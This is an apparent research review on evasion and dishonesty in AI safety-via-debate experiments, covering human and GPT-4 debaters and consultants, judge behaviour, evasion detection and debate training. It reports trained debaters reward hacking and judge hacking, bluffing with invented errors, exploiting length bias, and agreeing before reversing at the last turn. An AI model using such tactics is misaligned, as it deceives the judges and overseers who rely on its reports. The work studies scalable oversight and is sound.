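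A judge might fail to get the evidence because the consultant dodged a good question, or because the judge asked about the wrong part of the story or never asked, so the 52% doesn't measure how often consultants were evasive. The researchers also knew the right answer when they labelled the mistakes, which makes a missing passage look more obvious than it was to the judge.

Judges of consultancies read more of the story than judges of debates did, so a shortage of quotes was not their problem. A consultancy revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% for a debate. Consultants supplied an average of 402 characters of new quotes per round, compared with 362 from the two debaters together. But a dishonest consultant had chosen most of what the judges of consultancies read.

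In a debate, the opponent can answer a question that the dishonest debater dodges, so the judge doesn't need to know which passage to ask for, or even that it exists. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent can't refute it, so debaters can persuade a judge with fewer quotes than a consultant, who has no opponent.

This depends on the opponent finding the passage. In 7% of all human debates, judges reached the wrong verdict after the honest debater failed to use important evidence, while in 14% of all human consultancies they did so after failing to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

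### A consultant who answered every request

Michael and colleagues published a consultancy on the same question as the "Cool War" debate about Pashkov's arms sale. The consultant defended the wrong answer, that Pashkov wanted trouble for the Americans rather than scapegoats. Several sentences in the consultant's opening also appear in the dishonest debater's opening, so the same person may have written both.

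| Speech | What the judge had asked for | What the consultant gave | Judge's credence in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Background, and Pashkov's remark that his side favours any disturbance near the United States | 50% |
| 2 | To carry on | The scene leading up to the sale, including the remark | 50% |
| 3 | Certified versions of lines the consultant had typed out | The sale itself, partly certified | 50% |
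| 4 | Evidence that Pashkov wanted trouble for the Americans | The remark again, and an outline of later events | 50% |
| 5 | The evidence that the other side would use | The Cubans' arrest, with the quote cut short | 30% |
| 6 | A fuller summary | A summary that left out the arrest | 50% |
| 7 | The first 500 characters of the story | The opening | 50% |
| 8 | The last 500 characters | The ending | 54% |
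| 9 | Evidence of Pashkov's intentions | A request to rephrase the question, and the remark again | 50% |
| 10 | Pashkov's own words or thoughts | The remark again | 50% |
| 11 | Proof that this was the real Pashkov and not his double | Quotes about who was disguised as whom | 40% |

The judge suspected an omission early and, before the third speech, warned the consultant that they were watching for any line the consultant avoided quoting. The consultant replied "Sure!" and typed out the sale scene, including the line where an invoice goes into Pashkov's pocket. That line means little without the later scene with the stolen car, and the consultant never mentioned that scene.

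The outline in the fourth speech contained another clue, which the judge didn't ask about. In it, Pashkov says to give the Cubans enough and make sure they stay in town, meaning Stockholm. That is an odd place to keep people he supposedly wanted to cause trouble near the United States, but someone who needed scapegoats for a crime in Stockholm would have had a good reason to keep them there.

The judge asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other answer. This was the most promising question in the consultancy, but the response made things worse. The consultant cheerfully agreed, then used most of the quote allowance on a conversation about Pashkov's face after plastic surgery. They quoted the report of the Cubans' arrest only after that, saying they had run out of room and could certify the rest next turn.

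The consultant's quote ends a few words before Pashkov asks whether the Cubans deny stealing the ambulance and is told they say "a fat little Russian" framed them. In the debate, the honest debater quoted this exchange in the opening statement. The consultant instead described the arrest as the capture of Pashkov's partners and added that it would be hard to build a case on it. The judge's credence in the wrong answer rose from 50% to 70%.

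The judge then asked for a summary, and neither of them returned to the unfinished quote. The summary covered the kidnapping and the surgery but left out the arrest and the stolen car. The consultant had said the end of the story was extremely confusing, which offered an innocent explanation for these omissions.

Asking for the beginning and end of the story was a sensible way to get text that the consultant hadn't chosen. But 500 characters is only about 1.5% of a story this long, and the passages about the invoice and the arrest were in the middle.

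In the last few speeches, the judge asked about Pashkov's motives, the subject of the question. The consultant said they were a little lost, asked the judge to rephrase, and promised to help in the meantime. The judge's wording had been unclear, so the request was reasonable. But the consultant mainly offered the remark about disturbances, which appeared in five of the eleven speeches. When the judge asked for Pashkov's own words, the consultant admitted to repeating the quote but said nothing could be more explicit. The judge apologised and moved on to whether the speaker was really Pashkov.

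The judge finally gave the wrong answer a 60% probability, while noting that "evidence could be being hidden here". Under the experiment's scoring rule, the judge scored about −1.8 after ten extra rounds, whereas stopping immediately at 50% would have scored −1. The judge in the debate needed only three speeches from each side and scored about −0.1.

### Why suspicion did not become a verdict

The judge suspected the right thing and still leaned the wrong way. Part of the explanation is that an unsuccessful search for contrary evidence favours the consultant. Honest consultants often have no strong contrary evidence to reveal, while dishonest ones have some and may fail to hide it. Suppose, to simplify, that an honest consultant never has any and that a dishonest one manages to hide it with probability *c*. Starting from even odds, the probability that the consultant is honest after an unsuccessful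 search is

1/(1 + *c*).

If dishonest consultants hide the evidence two thirds of the time, the probability that the consultant's answer is correct is 60%, which matches the judge's final credence. If they always hide it, the probability is 50%. A general suspicion that the consultant is hiding something can therefore bring the judge back to even odds, but can't by itself justify voting against the consultant. The judge would also need to see something that a dishonest consultant is more likely to do, such as refusing a clear request that an honest one could easily meet.

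This consultant never openly refused a request and answered each one with a friendly reply and some text from the story. The most suspicious behaviour was leaving material out of the replies, such as the rest of the arrest scene. To catch that omission, the judge would have had to remember the offer to quote the rest of the scene and notice that the consultant never did.

Judges had similar doubts about honest consultants. In a randomly selected consultancy on "The Desert and the Stars", the judge also worried that the consultant might have left out key evidence. The judge still voted 98% for the consultant's answer, which was correct. If judges suspect honest and dishonest consultants equally often, their suspicion doesn't help them tell the two apart. In discussions with the researchers, judges agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than debates because they couldn't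 tell whether a consultant was lying or hiding something.

The judge also had no competing account of the story. They had seen the invoice and the arrest, but nobody had explained how the two were connected. To vote for the scapegoat answer, the judge would have had to work out the frame-up alone, or take the consultant's apparent evasiveness as a sign that an explanation existed. In the debate, the opponent supplied that explanation.

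*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk by the experiment's lead author, suggests that judges could accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly working in good faith, and that opponents could help enforce this. Such a rule would probably not have helped in this consultancy, because the consultant sounded cooperative throughout and no opponent was there to point out the unfinished quote.

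The 40% deception rate doesn't show how unsure a judge like this one was, because it counts 60% confidence in the wrong answer as a full deception, just like 99%. But judges in consultancies were generally overconfident, even when their confidence was below 90%, while judges of debates between people tended to be underconfident in that range. Many consultancy judges may therefore have made too little allowance for what they hadn't seen.

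One judge did hold evasiveness against a dishonest consultant. In the consultancy on "Muck Man", the judge asked for the text between two quotes, and the consultant left out part of it. The judge voted 90% for the right answer and said that the "dodginess around the quotes" hadn't helped the consultant's case. However, the judge had already reached 90% a turn earlier, after reading in the missing words that hardly anyone wanted the treatment the consultant presented as a source of superpowers. The evasion seems to have mattered mainly because it led the judge to demand those words.

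Both of these consultancies were hand-picked. Michael and colleagues also published five randomly selected human consultancies, but all five consultants happened to be honest. The published transcripts therefore include no randomly selected example of a person defending a wrong answer without an opponent.

### Debaters who produced no evidence

In two of the five randomly selected debates, debaters who failed to support their answers did much worse. One was the dishonest debater in "Cosmic Yo-Yo", who never showed that the grandfather had bought the asteroid.

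Most of the change in that judge's credence came before the judge had asked for anything, when the honest debater quoted the rule about asteroid ownership. On the experiment's logarithmic scoring scale, the opening statements moved the judge 0.77 bits towards the right answer, and the two later rounds together added 0.22 bits. The honest debater also spoke in those rounds, so the later change can't be attributed entirely to the missing evidence.

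Those rounds did nothing to change which side was winning, but they cut the dishonest debater's own score from −2.74 to −6.64.

In "The Princess and the Physicist", the judge's confidence in the honest debater rose from 75% to 99% after the dishonest debater answered a request for evidence with a joke. For the reply alone to justify that change, a dishonest debater would have to be 33 times as likely as an honest one to make the joke. The judge explained the change by saying that the debate had taken too long and that the debater's emojis were annoying even if the debater was the honest one.

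This verdict was correct, but it is weak evidence that judges can recognise evasion. A judge who votes against annoying debaters will be right when dishonest debaters are more annoying, but would also wrongly vote against an honest debater who made the same joke.

Debaters without evidence did not always lose. The dishonest debater in "Jupiter's Joke", also from the random sample, won without any direct evidence of a ransom plan, and the judge thought neither side had shown what the joke was. In "Cosmic Yo-Yo", by contrast, the opponent had already quoted the rule that settled the question. These judges were comparing two cases, so a missing answer hurt a debater most when the opponent had a better case.

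Debaters can lose for lack of evidence even when they are entirely open about it. In a hand-picked debate about two doctors' specialties in the story "Rx", one debater began by saying, correctly, that both available answers were wrong, then admitted that the evidence for half of their assigned answer was sparse. The judge voted 60% for the other side, partly because of that lack of evidence. The evasive debater in "Cosmic Yo-Yo" lost by much more but also faced a much stronger opposing case, so we can't tell from comparing the two debates how much judges penalised the evasion itself.

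### What the researchers recorded but did not analyse

No published analysis of the New York University experiment measures how often debaters evaded questions or how evasion affected verdicts. The closest substitute is the participants' ratings of how much each side engaged with the other's arguments and responded to the judge's concerns.

Michael and colleagues report that judges gave human debaters an average of 2.5 out of 5 for clash, significantly more than they gave AI debaters. The paper doesn't give separate clash scores for honest and dishonest debaters, or any average scores for responding to the judge. The description of the experiment's data release, *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"* (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023), doesn't separate honest from dishonest debaters either, nor does the lead author's later talk, which repeats the accuracy and calibration results.

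Even if that breakdown existed, it would be hard to interpret, because participants filled in the forms after seeing the correct answer, when judges already knew which debater had been dishonest. A judge who has just learned that a debater was defending the wrong answer may remember a vague reply as a dodge. Dishonest debaters could then get lower ratings even if they had answered as many questions as honest ones.

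Labelling the transcripts would avoid this problem. A reader who didn't know the right answer could mark each request from the judge and whether the next reply supplied the information. Based on average session lengths, judges chose to continue about 550 times, roughly 260 in debates and 290 in consultancies. They gave a credence each time, so researchers could compare the changes in credence that followed answers with those that followed non-answers.

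Consultancies would give a cleaner comparison than debates, because only the consultant speaks between one credence and the next. In a debate, a change in the judge's credence may be due to the opponent's speech. A proper test would also keep the questions the same, by showing different judges the same transcript with either a direct or an evasive answer.

Few debate datasets record the arguments, the evidence and the judge's reasons together, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues point out in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*. The New York University transcripts come close, since they contain the speeches, the certified quotes and the judges' comments and credences.

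*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a more recent experiment with human judges, does include a separate rating of each side's responsiveness. But a language model gives that rating, which is one of six scores, each out of five. A side needs 27 points out of 30 to pass, so it could score only 2 for responsiveness and still pass with full marks on the rest. The judges also couldn't ask questions, so the rating can't show how they would treat a debater who dodged one.

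## Language models as evasive debaters and as judges of evasion

GPT-4 also took part in the New York University experiment, in 87 debates and 76 consultancies in the summer of 2023. Language models have improved so much since then that its error rates are out of date. Its transcripts are still useful because GPT-4 often failed to give judges what they asked for, whichever answer it was defending.

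### GPT-4 and the repeated quote

Judges rated GPT-4 at 1.6 out of 5 for clash, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Michael and colleagues found that 35% of the quoted material in GPT-4's debates had appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% in human debates. Two GPT-4 debaters together supplied 127 characters of new quotes per round, about a third of what two people supplied.

GPT-4's instructions told it twice not to reuse a quote and pointed out how directly the debaters in the example transcripts engaged with the judge. Its repetition despite these instructions looks more like a lack of skill than a tactic.

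For example, a judge had to decide a debate between two copies of GPT-4 about "The Cool War." The honest debater defended the scapegoat answer, as in the human debate.

| Judge's request | Honest debater | Dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| None (opening statements) | Says that Pashkov framed the Cubans with an invoice, but quotes only his remark about favouring disturbances near the United States | Quotes the same remark |
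| Respond to each other and explain whose reading of the shared quote is better | Calls the remark part of a diversion and quotes it again | Calls the remark a plain statement of intent and quotes it again |
| Say what Pashkov's plans are (both), and quote examples of his tactics (honest debater) | Says that the story doesn't define the plans, and repeats the remark | Says that the plans aren't fully clear, and repeats the remark |
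| Summarise the story with quotes about the plot | Repeats the remark and adds a line about an invoice found in a stolen car | Gives the same two quotes |
| Be more specific and use up the quote allowance | Gives the same two quotes | Gives the same two quotes |

The remark about disturbances appears in all ten of these speeches. The judge initially gave the correct answer a 60% probability, lowered it to 50% after the opening statements and kept it there for the next three rounds.

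Both debaters were wrong about the plans. The story contains Pashkov's orders to go to Stockholm and switch places with an American colonel, and the dishonest human debater had quoted them in an opening statement. A straight answer would have helped the honest copy of GPT-4, because the kidnapping explains why Pashkov needed someone to take the blame, so its non-answer was not an evasion. The dishonest copy had more to gain from keeping the plans vague, but it wrote almost the same thing.

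As in the earlier calculation, the judge can learn nothing about honesty when both debaters fail in the same way. The economists' disclosure argument would also have misled a judge here, because it implies that a debater who leaves room unused has nothing better to show. The two quotes took up about 160 of the 250 characters allowed, but the honest debater left out better evidence, the Cubans' complaint that someone had framed them. Milgrom's argument assumes a salesman who knows which facts help him and can always produce them, and GPT-4 could do neither reliably.

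### Dishonest consultants who gave themselves away

In consultancy, judges questioning GPT-4 were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants showed the opposite pattern, with judges right about 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest and, from the counts given earlier, about 88% when the consultant was honest.

The gap between GPT-4's two figures could be due to chance. The figures are consistent with 33 and 28 correct verdicts out of 38, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. The difference between dishonest GPT-4 and dishonest people, 87% against 60%, is much less likely to be due to chance.

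Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4 in clumsy lies or got it to make a good case for the other side. Either one is strong evidence that a consultant is defending the wrong answer. An honest consultant makes no such slips, so the judge is always left with some doubt. Participants in the feedback sessions advised asking an AI consultant about the other answer or for a summary of the whole story, because a model defending the wrong answer would often reveal the right one.

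In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy varied more from judge to judge in AI consultancies than in any other format. Skilled judges could apparently learn a lot by questioning GPT-4, but they did so by provoking a slip. A judge who simply penalised unanswered requests would have penalised honest consultants as well.

The advantage shrank once researchers selected for persuasive arguments. Khan and colleagues had a later version, GPT-4-Turbo, write up to 32 candidate arguments at a time and used another model to pick the most persuasive. Consultants defending wrong answers gained more from this than consultants defending right ones. The researchers attribute this to developers having trained the models to be helpful and honest, so that they argued badly for wrong answers until something pushed them to explore deceptive approaches. Stronger debaters in the same study also repeated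 and invented fewer quotes. So the habits that gave GPT-4 away in 2023 are a poor guide to how a more capable model would dodge a question.

### Whether a judge's questions help

Several studies have let judges question AI debaters or consultants and found little benefit. Such questioning should improve verdicts if evasive debaters are a problem mainly because the judge can't press them.

Khan and colleagues compared their standard debates with interactive ones, in which a human judge could ask questions between rounds. Human judges were equally accurate in both, which surprised the researchers, because questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. In one consultancy format, people questioned the consultant themselves, and in the other they read a session in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions. Debate beat consultancy in both comparisons, so even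 people who could ask their own questions did better with an opponent present.

The null result leaves room for a modest effect. The whole test phase produced 953 human judgments. If about 240 of them came from each format, the comparison could easily miss a difference of five percentage points. Suppose that judges are wrong 12% of the time without questions, that a straight answer to a good question would correct half of those mistakes, that judges ask a good question in 40% of them, and that debaters answer half of the time. The gain would be

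12 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 percentage points,

and if debaters always answered, it would still be only 2.4 points. A study of this size could not tell the two cases apart. Equal accuracy is consistent with debaters who dodge constantly and with debaters who answer everything but are asked the wrong things.

When Khan and colleagues tested language models as judges on 400 questions, every judge was less accurate when the debaters were questioned. GPT-4-Turbo did the questioning, and several models, including GPT-4-Turbo, judged the same transcripts. Most of the judges were therefore reading replies to another model's questions, which may have missed their own uncertainties, but that can't explain why GPT-4-Turbo also did worse. The extra text may be part of the problem, since the weaker judges also lost accuracy when debates ran for more than two rounds.

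Questions played a larger role in consultancy. As Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive and accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that asking questions may make a model less inclined to agree with the consultant. This is the best evidence that an AI judge's questions can make a dishonest expert less persuasive, although the experiment changed the number of rounds and questions together.

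Later work is less encouraging. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), had weaker language models question a stronger consultant on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. Changing the number of turns made little difference. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judges were equally convinced whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one, so their questions evidently didn't expose the errors. The same judges did better when they read debates without asking questions. The researchers left out debates with questions from the judge, citing the earlier null result.

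Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made the same choice in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* after their preliminary runs with a newer model showed no significant effect on accuracy. Much of the research now omits the format most relevant to evasion because of a few comparisons of final accuracy.

Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those in the earlier studies, to argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know about. In their consultancies, a judge questioned the consultant over three rounds. The share of human participants with the correct answer fell from 51.25% before the session to 48.75% after. Those percentages fit a drop from 41 to 39 people out of 80, so consultancy made almost no net difference. Debates, in which nobody questioned the debaters, raised the share from 41.3% to 57.6%.

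The two groups started from different levels, and those who began further below 50% had more room to improve. Half of the consultants argued for the false statement, so a result near zero may combine moves towards the truth with moves away from it. If participants read prepared consultancies, as they read prepared debates, then they didn't ask the questions themselves and couldn't follow up on an evasive answer.

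All of these studies scored only the judge's verdict, so a debater who dodged every question still counted as a success if the judge voted for it. The results are good evidence that adding a question turn does not by itself make judges much more accurate, but they don't show how often AI debaters evade or whether judges notice.

Scoring replies would raise its own problems. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side language models took on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, then had them argue for both. Models persuaded the judge more often when defending the side they had favoured. But when another language model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those against the debater's own position higher, especially for clarity and relevance. These questions have no official answer, so neither side is the honest one in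 the sense used here. Still, a judge would look for relevance in a reply, and in this study arguments were not rated more relevant when the debater believed them.

### What language-model judges overlook

A judge has to compare a reply with the question to notice a dodge, and language models acting as judges have several tendencies that make this harder. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and found that GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, favoured the longer ones. Their judges also sometimes believed quotes that the interface had not verified, even though they were instructed to trust only verified ones. A debater who can't supply the requested evidence may therefore get away with inventing it.

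Free text seems to especially help the wrong side. Khan and colleagues found that judges were most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate when debaters could add their own arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. This supports checking the quotes on their own, as the judge in "Cosmic Yo-Yo" did.

Elasky and colleagues found a more basic failure in debates where one model solved a coding or logic problem and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's labels in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In the other two, the judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken. They reported the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. A judge who only summarises what each side said would probably record an evasive reply as that side's answer.

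In the three successful pairings, the critic was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing, so almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening position. As in the results on questions, a second expert who volunteers the right objection helps a weak judge more than further exchanges do. But code and logic puzzles suit this format because the judge can see the whole problem. When evidence is hidden from the judge, a later turn may be the only way to get it.

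### Rhetorical strategies close to evasion

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests whether a debater can win over human judges by style. The researchers used one of four strategies to rewrite one side's speeches in debates about detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. Two of the strategies come close to avoiding a question, though none of the four actually does so.

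| Strategy | Relation to evasion | Shift towards the side using it, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, which exploits the pull of information presented early | None | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies, such as a hasty generalisation or a straw man | A straw man replies to an argument the opponent didn't make | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | None, though it can make a vague reply sound precise | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
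| Verbosity | Extra words can bury a missing answer | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |

Taken together, the strategies shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong. No single strategy had a statistically significant effect. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but the four estimates are too close and too uncertain to rank.

These figures probably overstate what an average attempt would achieve, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away. The fallacies were of seven kinds, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the straw man. The number of speeches was also fixed, so a verbose debater couldn't use up rounds as a stalling one would.

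Only 30% of people who saw a rewritten debate correctly identified the side using a strategy. They voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the strategy may have protected them from it. But they were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just voted against a debater may be more willing to call that debater's arguments manipulative.

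### Detecting evasive answers automatically

A separate program could do the checking that judges neglect, and researchers have built datasets for this outside AI debate. "I Never Said That", published in 2024, contains questions and answers from interviews with American presidents. CLARITY, a public competition that is Task 6 of SemEval-2026, uses the same kind of material. Entrants' programs sort the answers into the same three groups that annotators used for Romanian politicians' answers, and then into finer categories. EvasionBench labels company managers' answers to analysts as direct, intermediate or fully evasive.

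No labelled collection of this kind exists for debates, so a program trained on answers from politicians or managers would have to work on unfamiliar text. It would probably recognize open refusals, which human annotators also find easy. Ambivalent replies would be harder to recognize, and a debater who knew about the program would write those.

Even a fairly good detector weakens the evidence. The program that Gow and colleagues used on company calls caught 79% of non-answers, and the counts given earlier imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of proper answers. Suppose it did equally well on consultancies in which, as before, dishonest consultants leave 40% of questions unanswered and honest ones 20%. The chance of a flag would then be

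dishonest: 0.4 × 0.79 + 0.6 × 0.09 ≈ 0.37,

honest: 0.2 × 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.09 ≈ 0.23.

The likelihood ratio drops from 2 to about 1.6, so one flag should raise the probability of dishonesty from 50% to 62%, compared with 67% for a non-answer that the judge had identified with certainty.

Even a perfect detector of non-answers would not show why a debater failed to answer. In GPT-4's debate about Pashkov, it would have correctly flagged both debaters' replies about his plans. The flags would be most useful as prompts to ask the question again. They could also catch hedged answers, which language-model judges may already treat differently from confident ones, whether or not the doubt is justified.

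### What debate training rewards

So far the debaters have been models trained for other purposes. A model trained to win debates could learn to evade whenever evasion won, and might become much better at it than GPT-4 was. Early training work used the hidden-story task. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win.

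The strongest recent evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. Reward hacking is when a model learns to exploit its judge's errors instead of doing the task better. In these experiments, one model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the fraction of "correct" votes, and Bob's is the fraction of "incorrect" votes. Some versions let Alice write a rebuttal, which earns the same reward as the solution.

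Training with a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer than training Alice alone, and the best accuracy on new problems was about 75% instead of 73%. These results are encouraging for debate as a training method, but they provide little evidence about evasion, because neither the judge nor the players have a turn to ask questions. Alice's rebuttal could also ignore Bob's point and still earn full reward if the judge voted for Alice, because the reward depends only on votes and on meeting length and format limits.

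Those limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. The researchers then penalised critiques and rebuttals that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This made training stable but left less room to explain a subtle error. In debates with questions, a word limit would stop a debater from hiding a non-answer in a long reply, but would also make "I ran out of space" a more believable excuse.

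Some habits the players learned resemble moves by human debaters. Bob often complained about ambiguities in a problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers, much as the dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics debates complained about loosely worded questions. The complaint seldom won most of the judge's votes but sometimes won a few, which earned him some reward. Alice occasionally declared a problem flawed instead of answering it, despite instructions stating that every problem had a solution. She did this both with and without a critic.

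One experiment also bears on the choice between evading and lying. The researchers told Bob to mislead a judge that they had deliberately weakened. At first Bob was vague and pedantic and often missed obvious mistakes. After training, Bob invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, and the judge fell for it. Alice had no rebuttal in this version, so only the weak judge could catch a false claim. The earlier calculation predicts lying when exposure is unlikely, as it was here. But Bob's early vagueness may have been incompetence more than caution, so the result fits the prediction without testing it.

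Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, trained debaters on mathematics problems with a similar division of roles, again without questions. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn correct and incorrect solutions alike in harsh, emphatic language. As training went on, the judge rejected correct solutions more often.

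In the longer version, which had a critique, a rebuttal and a final word from the critic, the critic learned something closer to evasion. It first agreed that the solution looked correct, which left the solver nothing to rebut, and then used the last turn to call the solution wrong. This resembles the ambush defence in English courts. If the judge could have asked the critic after the first critique whether it had found any error, the judge could have held that answer against the later reversal. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides give their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic heavily when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious.

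These patterns come mainly from one set of training runs, but the researchers expect the same protocol to produce them with other models, because the critic always gains from a rejection and always speaks last. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute for training that takes less compute. The method samples many solutions and many critiques of each, then asks the judge how likely the solver is to win. It can show which critiques persuade a judge, but not how debaters dodge questions, because, like the training protocol, it gives nobody a turn to ask them.

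## When honest debaters look evasive

Debaters defending the right answer also leave questions unanswered. Anyone who has read the story can often see why, but the judge hasn't read it, so a truthful "there's nothing about that" looks the same to them as the false denial that dishonest consultants were advised to try.

### When the story has no answer

In one of the randomly selected GPT-4 consultancies that Michael and colleagues published, the judge had to decide why a murderer in "Out of the Iron Womb!" was trying to kill a spaceman called Bo. GPT-4 defended the correct answer, that readers never find out. The other option was that the murderer was a rival of Bo's transport company. GPT-4 listed plot points on request and quoted the scene in which a man poisons Bo's partner. When asked for evidence against the rivalry, it replied that nothing in the text suggested one.

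The judge stayed at 50% until the last speech, then put the probability of the right answer at 1%. The judge found it suspicious that evidence came only on request, and complained that GPT-4 had never disproved the other answer.

GPT-4 had little evidence to disprove the rivalry, because no single quote can show that a character lacks a motive. Quoting an entire story of average length, at 500 certified characters a turn, would take about 55 turns. The deductions would total about 2.7 points, while a judge at 50% can gain at most one point by learning the truth. In a debate, the opponent could have been challenged to quote evidence of the rivalry, and a failure to do so would have supported GPT-4's answer.

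A tip from the New York University feedback sessions is that judges in this position should ask for evidence against the other answer, since that makes it harder for a consultant to reply that the evidence isn't in the story. A dishonest consultant may be unable to meet this request, but an honest one whose answer is that something never happens can't meet it either.

Human consultants sometimes admitted such gaps and were believed. In "The Desert and the Stars", the question was about the highest authority that any woman holds, and the honest consultant began by saying that the story contained nothing explicit about it. The consultant later offered to paste in the whole story over five rounds, then withdrew the offer after realising it was 6,500 words, not 6,500 characters. Withdrawing an offer of evidence looks a lot like stalling, but the consultant explained the mistake and quoted two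 passages about farming, which the judge had asked about. The judge's confidence fell only from 82% to 81%.

Candour hurt the honest consultant more in "The Soul Eaters", at least for a round. The judge asked why a spaceship had to cut its jets before it could use its magnetic plates. The consultant said the story never explained this, and had already conceded that parts of the other answer were true. The judge's confidence in the right answer fell from 67% to 41%. The consultant then apologised, said that trying to be fair to the other answer had probably been confusing, and explained the case again more simply. The judge's confidence in the right answer ended at 90%.

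All five honest consultants in the random human sample won, with final credences between 89% and 99%. A consultant can evidently admit a gap and still win, but these consultants had no opponent to call the admission evasive.

### Limits, obvious points and faulty questions

Honest debaters can also look evasive simply because they run out of room. In a debate about "The Five Hells of Orion", both debaters used up their quotes in the opening statements and promised more in the next speech. The judge, already 99% confident in the right answer, ended the debate before either could give that speech.

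A debater may also skip a point because it seems too obvious to need evidence. In the debate over why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans, the honest debater's opening statement focused on how he framed them and barely mentioned the sale. The judge called this "a little sketchy" and leaned towards the other side. The debater protested that the question already took the sale for granted. A debater who knows the whole story easily forgets how little of it the judge has seen. Participants in the feedback sessions were advised to answer even questions that seemed unimportant.

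Sometimes neither of the answers being debated is correct. This happened in the debate about the two doctors in "Rx", where the honest debater had to defend "unknown". The story gives the doctors' specialties as medicine and surgery, but the honest debater claimed that they had none and shared the work. This was false, but the honest side won. If asked directly what the story says about the specialties, the honest debater would have had to either dodge the question or undermine the answer they had been told to defend.

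Questions this bad are uncommon, but debaters fairly often had doubts about the official answer. They rated 10% of official answers as wholly arguable and another 3% as probably or definitely wrong. By their own ratings, the honest debater had no clearly correct answer to defend about one time in eight.

### "Stalemate in Space"

In one hand-picked debate, an honest debater lost after being accused of vagueness. In "Stalemate in Space", a spy called Evelyn works for an enemy commander, Perat, who can read minds. The question was about their relationship, and the right answer was that Perat trusted Evelyn because she had fooled him, while the wrong answer was that he manipulated her by reading her true consciousness.

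| Point in the debate | Judge's credence in the right answer | Judge's main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Before the opening statements | 50% | None |
| After the opening statements | 35% | Both cases have gaps, and the honest debater's are larger |
| After the second speeches | 75% | Who killed Evelyn's father, and whether Perat saw her true thoughts |
| After the third speeches | 33% | Neither side has proved its main point |
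| After the fourth speeches | 1% | No evidence that another woman was on the balcony |

The balcony mattered because the dishonest debater said that Perat had manipulated Evelyn into shooting her father, Lord Kane. The honest debater replied that another woman had shot him while Evelyn watched. The dishonest debater accused the honest one of muddling the debate with vague language, and said "the woman" with the gun was Evelyn. The judge ruled against the honest debater for failing to show that anyone else was there.

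Michael and colleagues say that the honest debater lied on purpose and lost because the opponent exposed the lie. A deliberate lie would fit the story, in which Evelyn shoots her father. The honest debater also cited a later reference to a missing woman prisoner as proof of a second woman, although that prisoner is Evelyn too. But we can't rule out a misreading from the transcript alone, because the narrator switches from Evelyn's name to "the woman" just before the shot.

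The second part needs some qualification, because the judge doesn't mention a lie in the closing comment. The judge says that the honest debater gave no evidence of the other woman's presence and that the opponent's proof was better. The two explanations are compatible, since the evidence was missing only because the claim was false. But a judge reading this debate would have seen the honest debater repeatedly fail to support a claim, as an evasive debater might.

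The dishonest debater was evasive on the more important point. When the judge asked for evidence that Perat read Evelyn's "true" consciousness, the debater talked about the shooting and a forged visa instead. The judge noticed the missing evidence, and also that the debater had never responded to a quote describing Perat's probe as easy to elude. In the last speech, the dishonest debater merely asserted that Perat had seen her true consciousness, but by then the judge was deciding who had shot Lord Kane. The judge identified the shooter correctly and still reached the wrong verdict, because who fired the gun doesn't settle whether Perat could see through Evelyn.

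The lie was also unnecessary. In the story, Evelyn considers shooting Perat to save her father, but obeys his order because killing him wouldn't help her carry out her mission. Perat then apologises for the order and seems to suspect nothing. An honest debater could have admitted the shooting and used it as strong evidence that Evelyn had fooled Perat.

### "Jupiter's Joke"

The judge in "Jupiter's Joke" also penalized the honest debater, this time for admitting a mistake. The dishonest debater won despite conceding that there was no direct evidence of a ransom plan.

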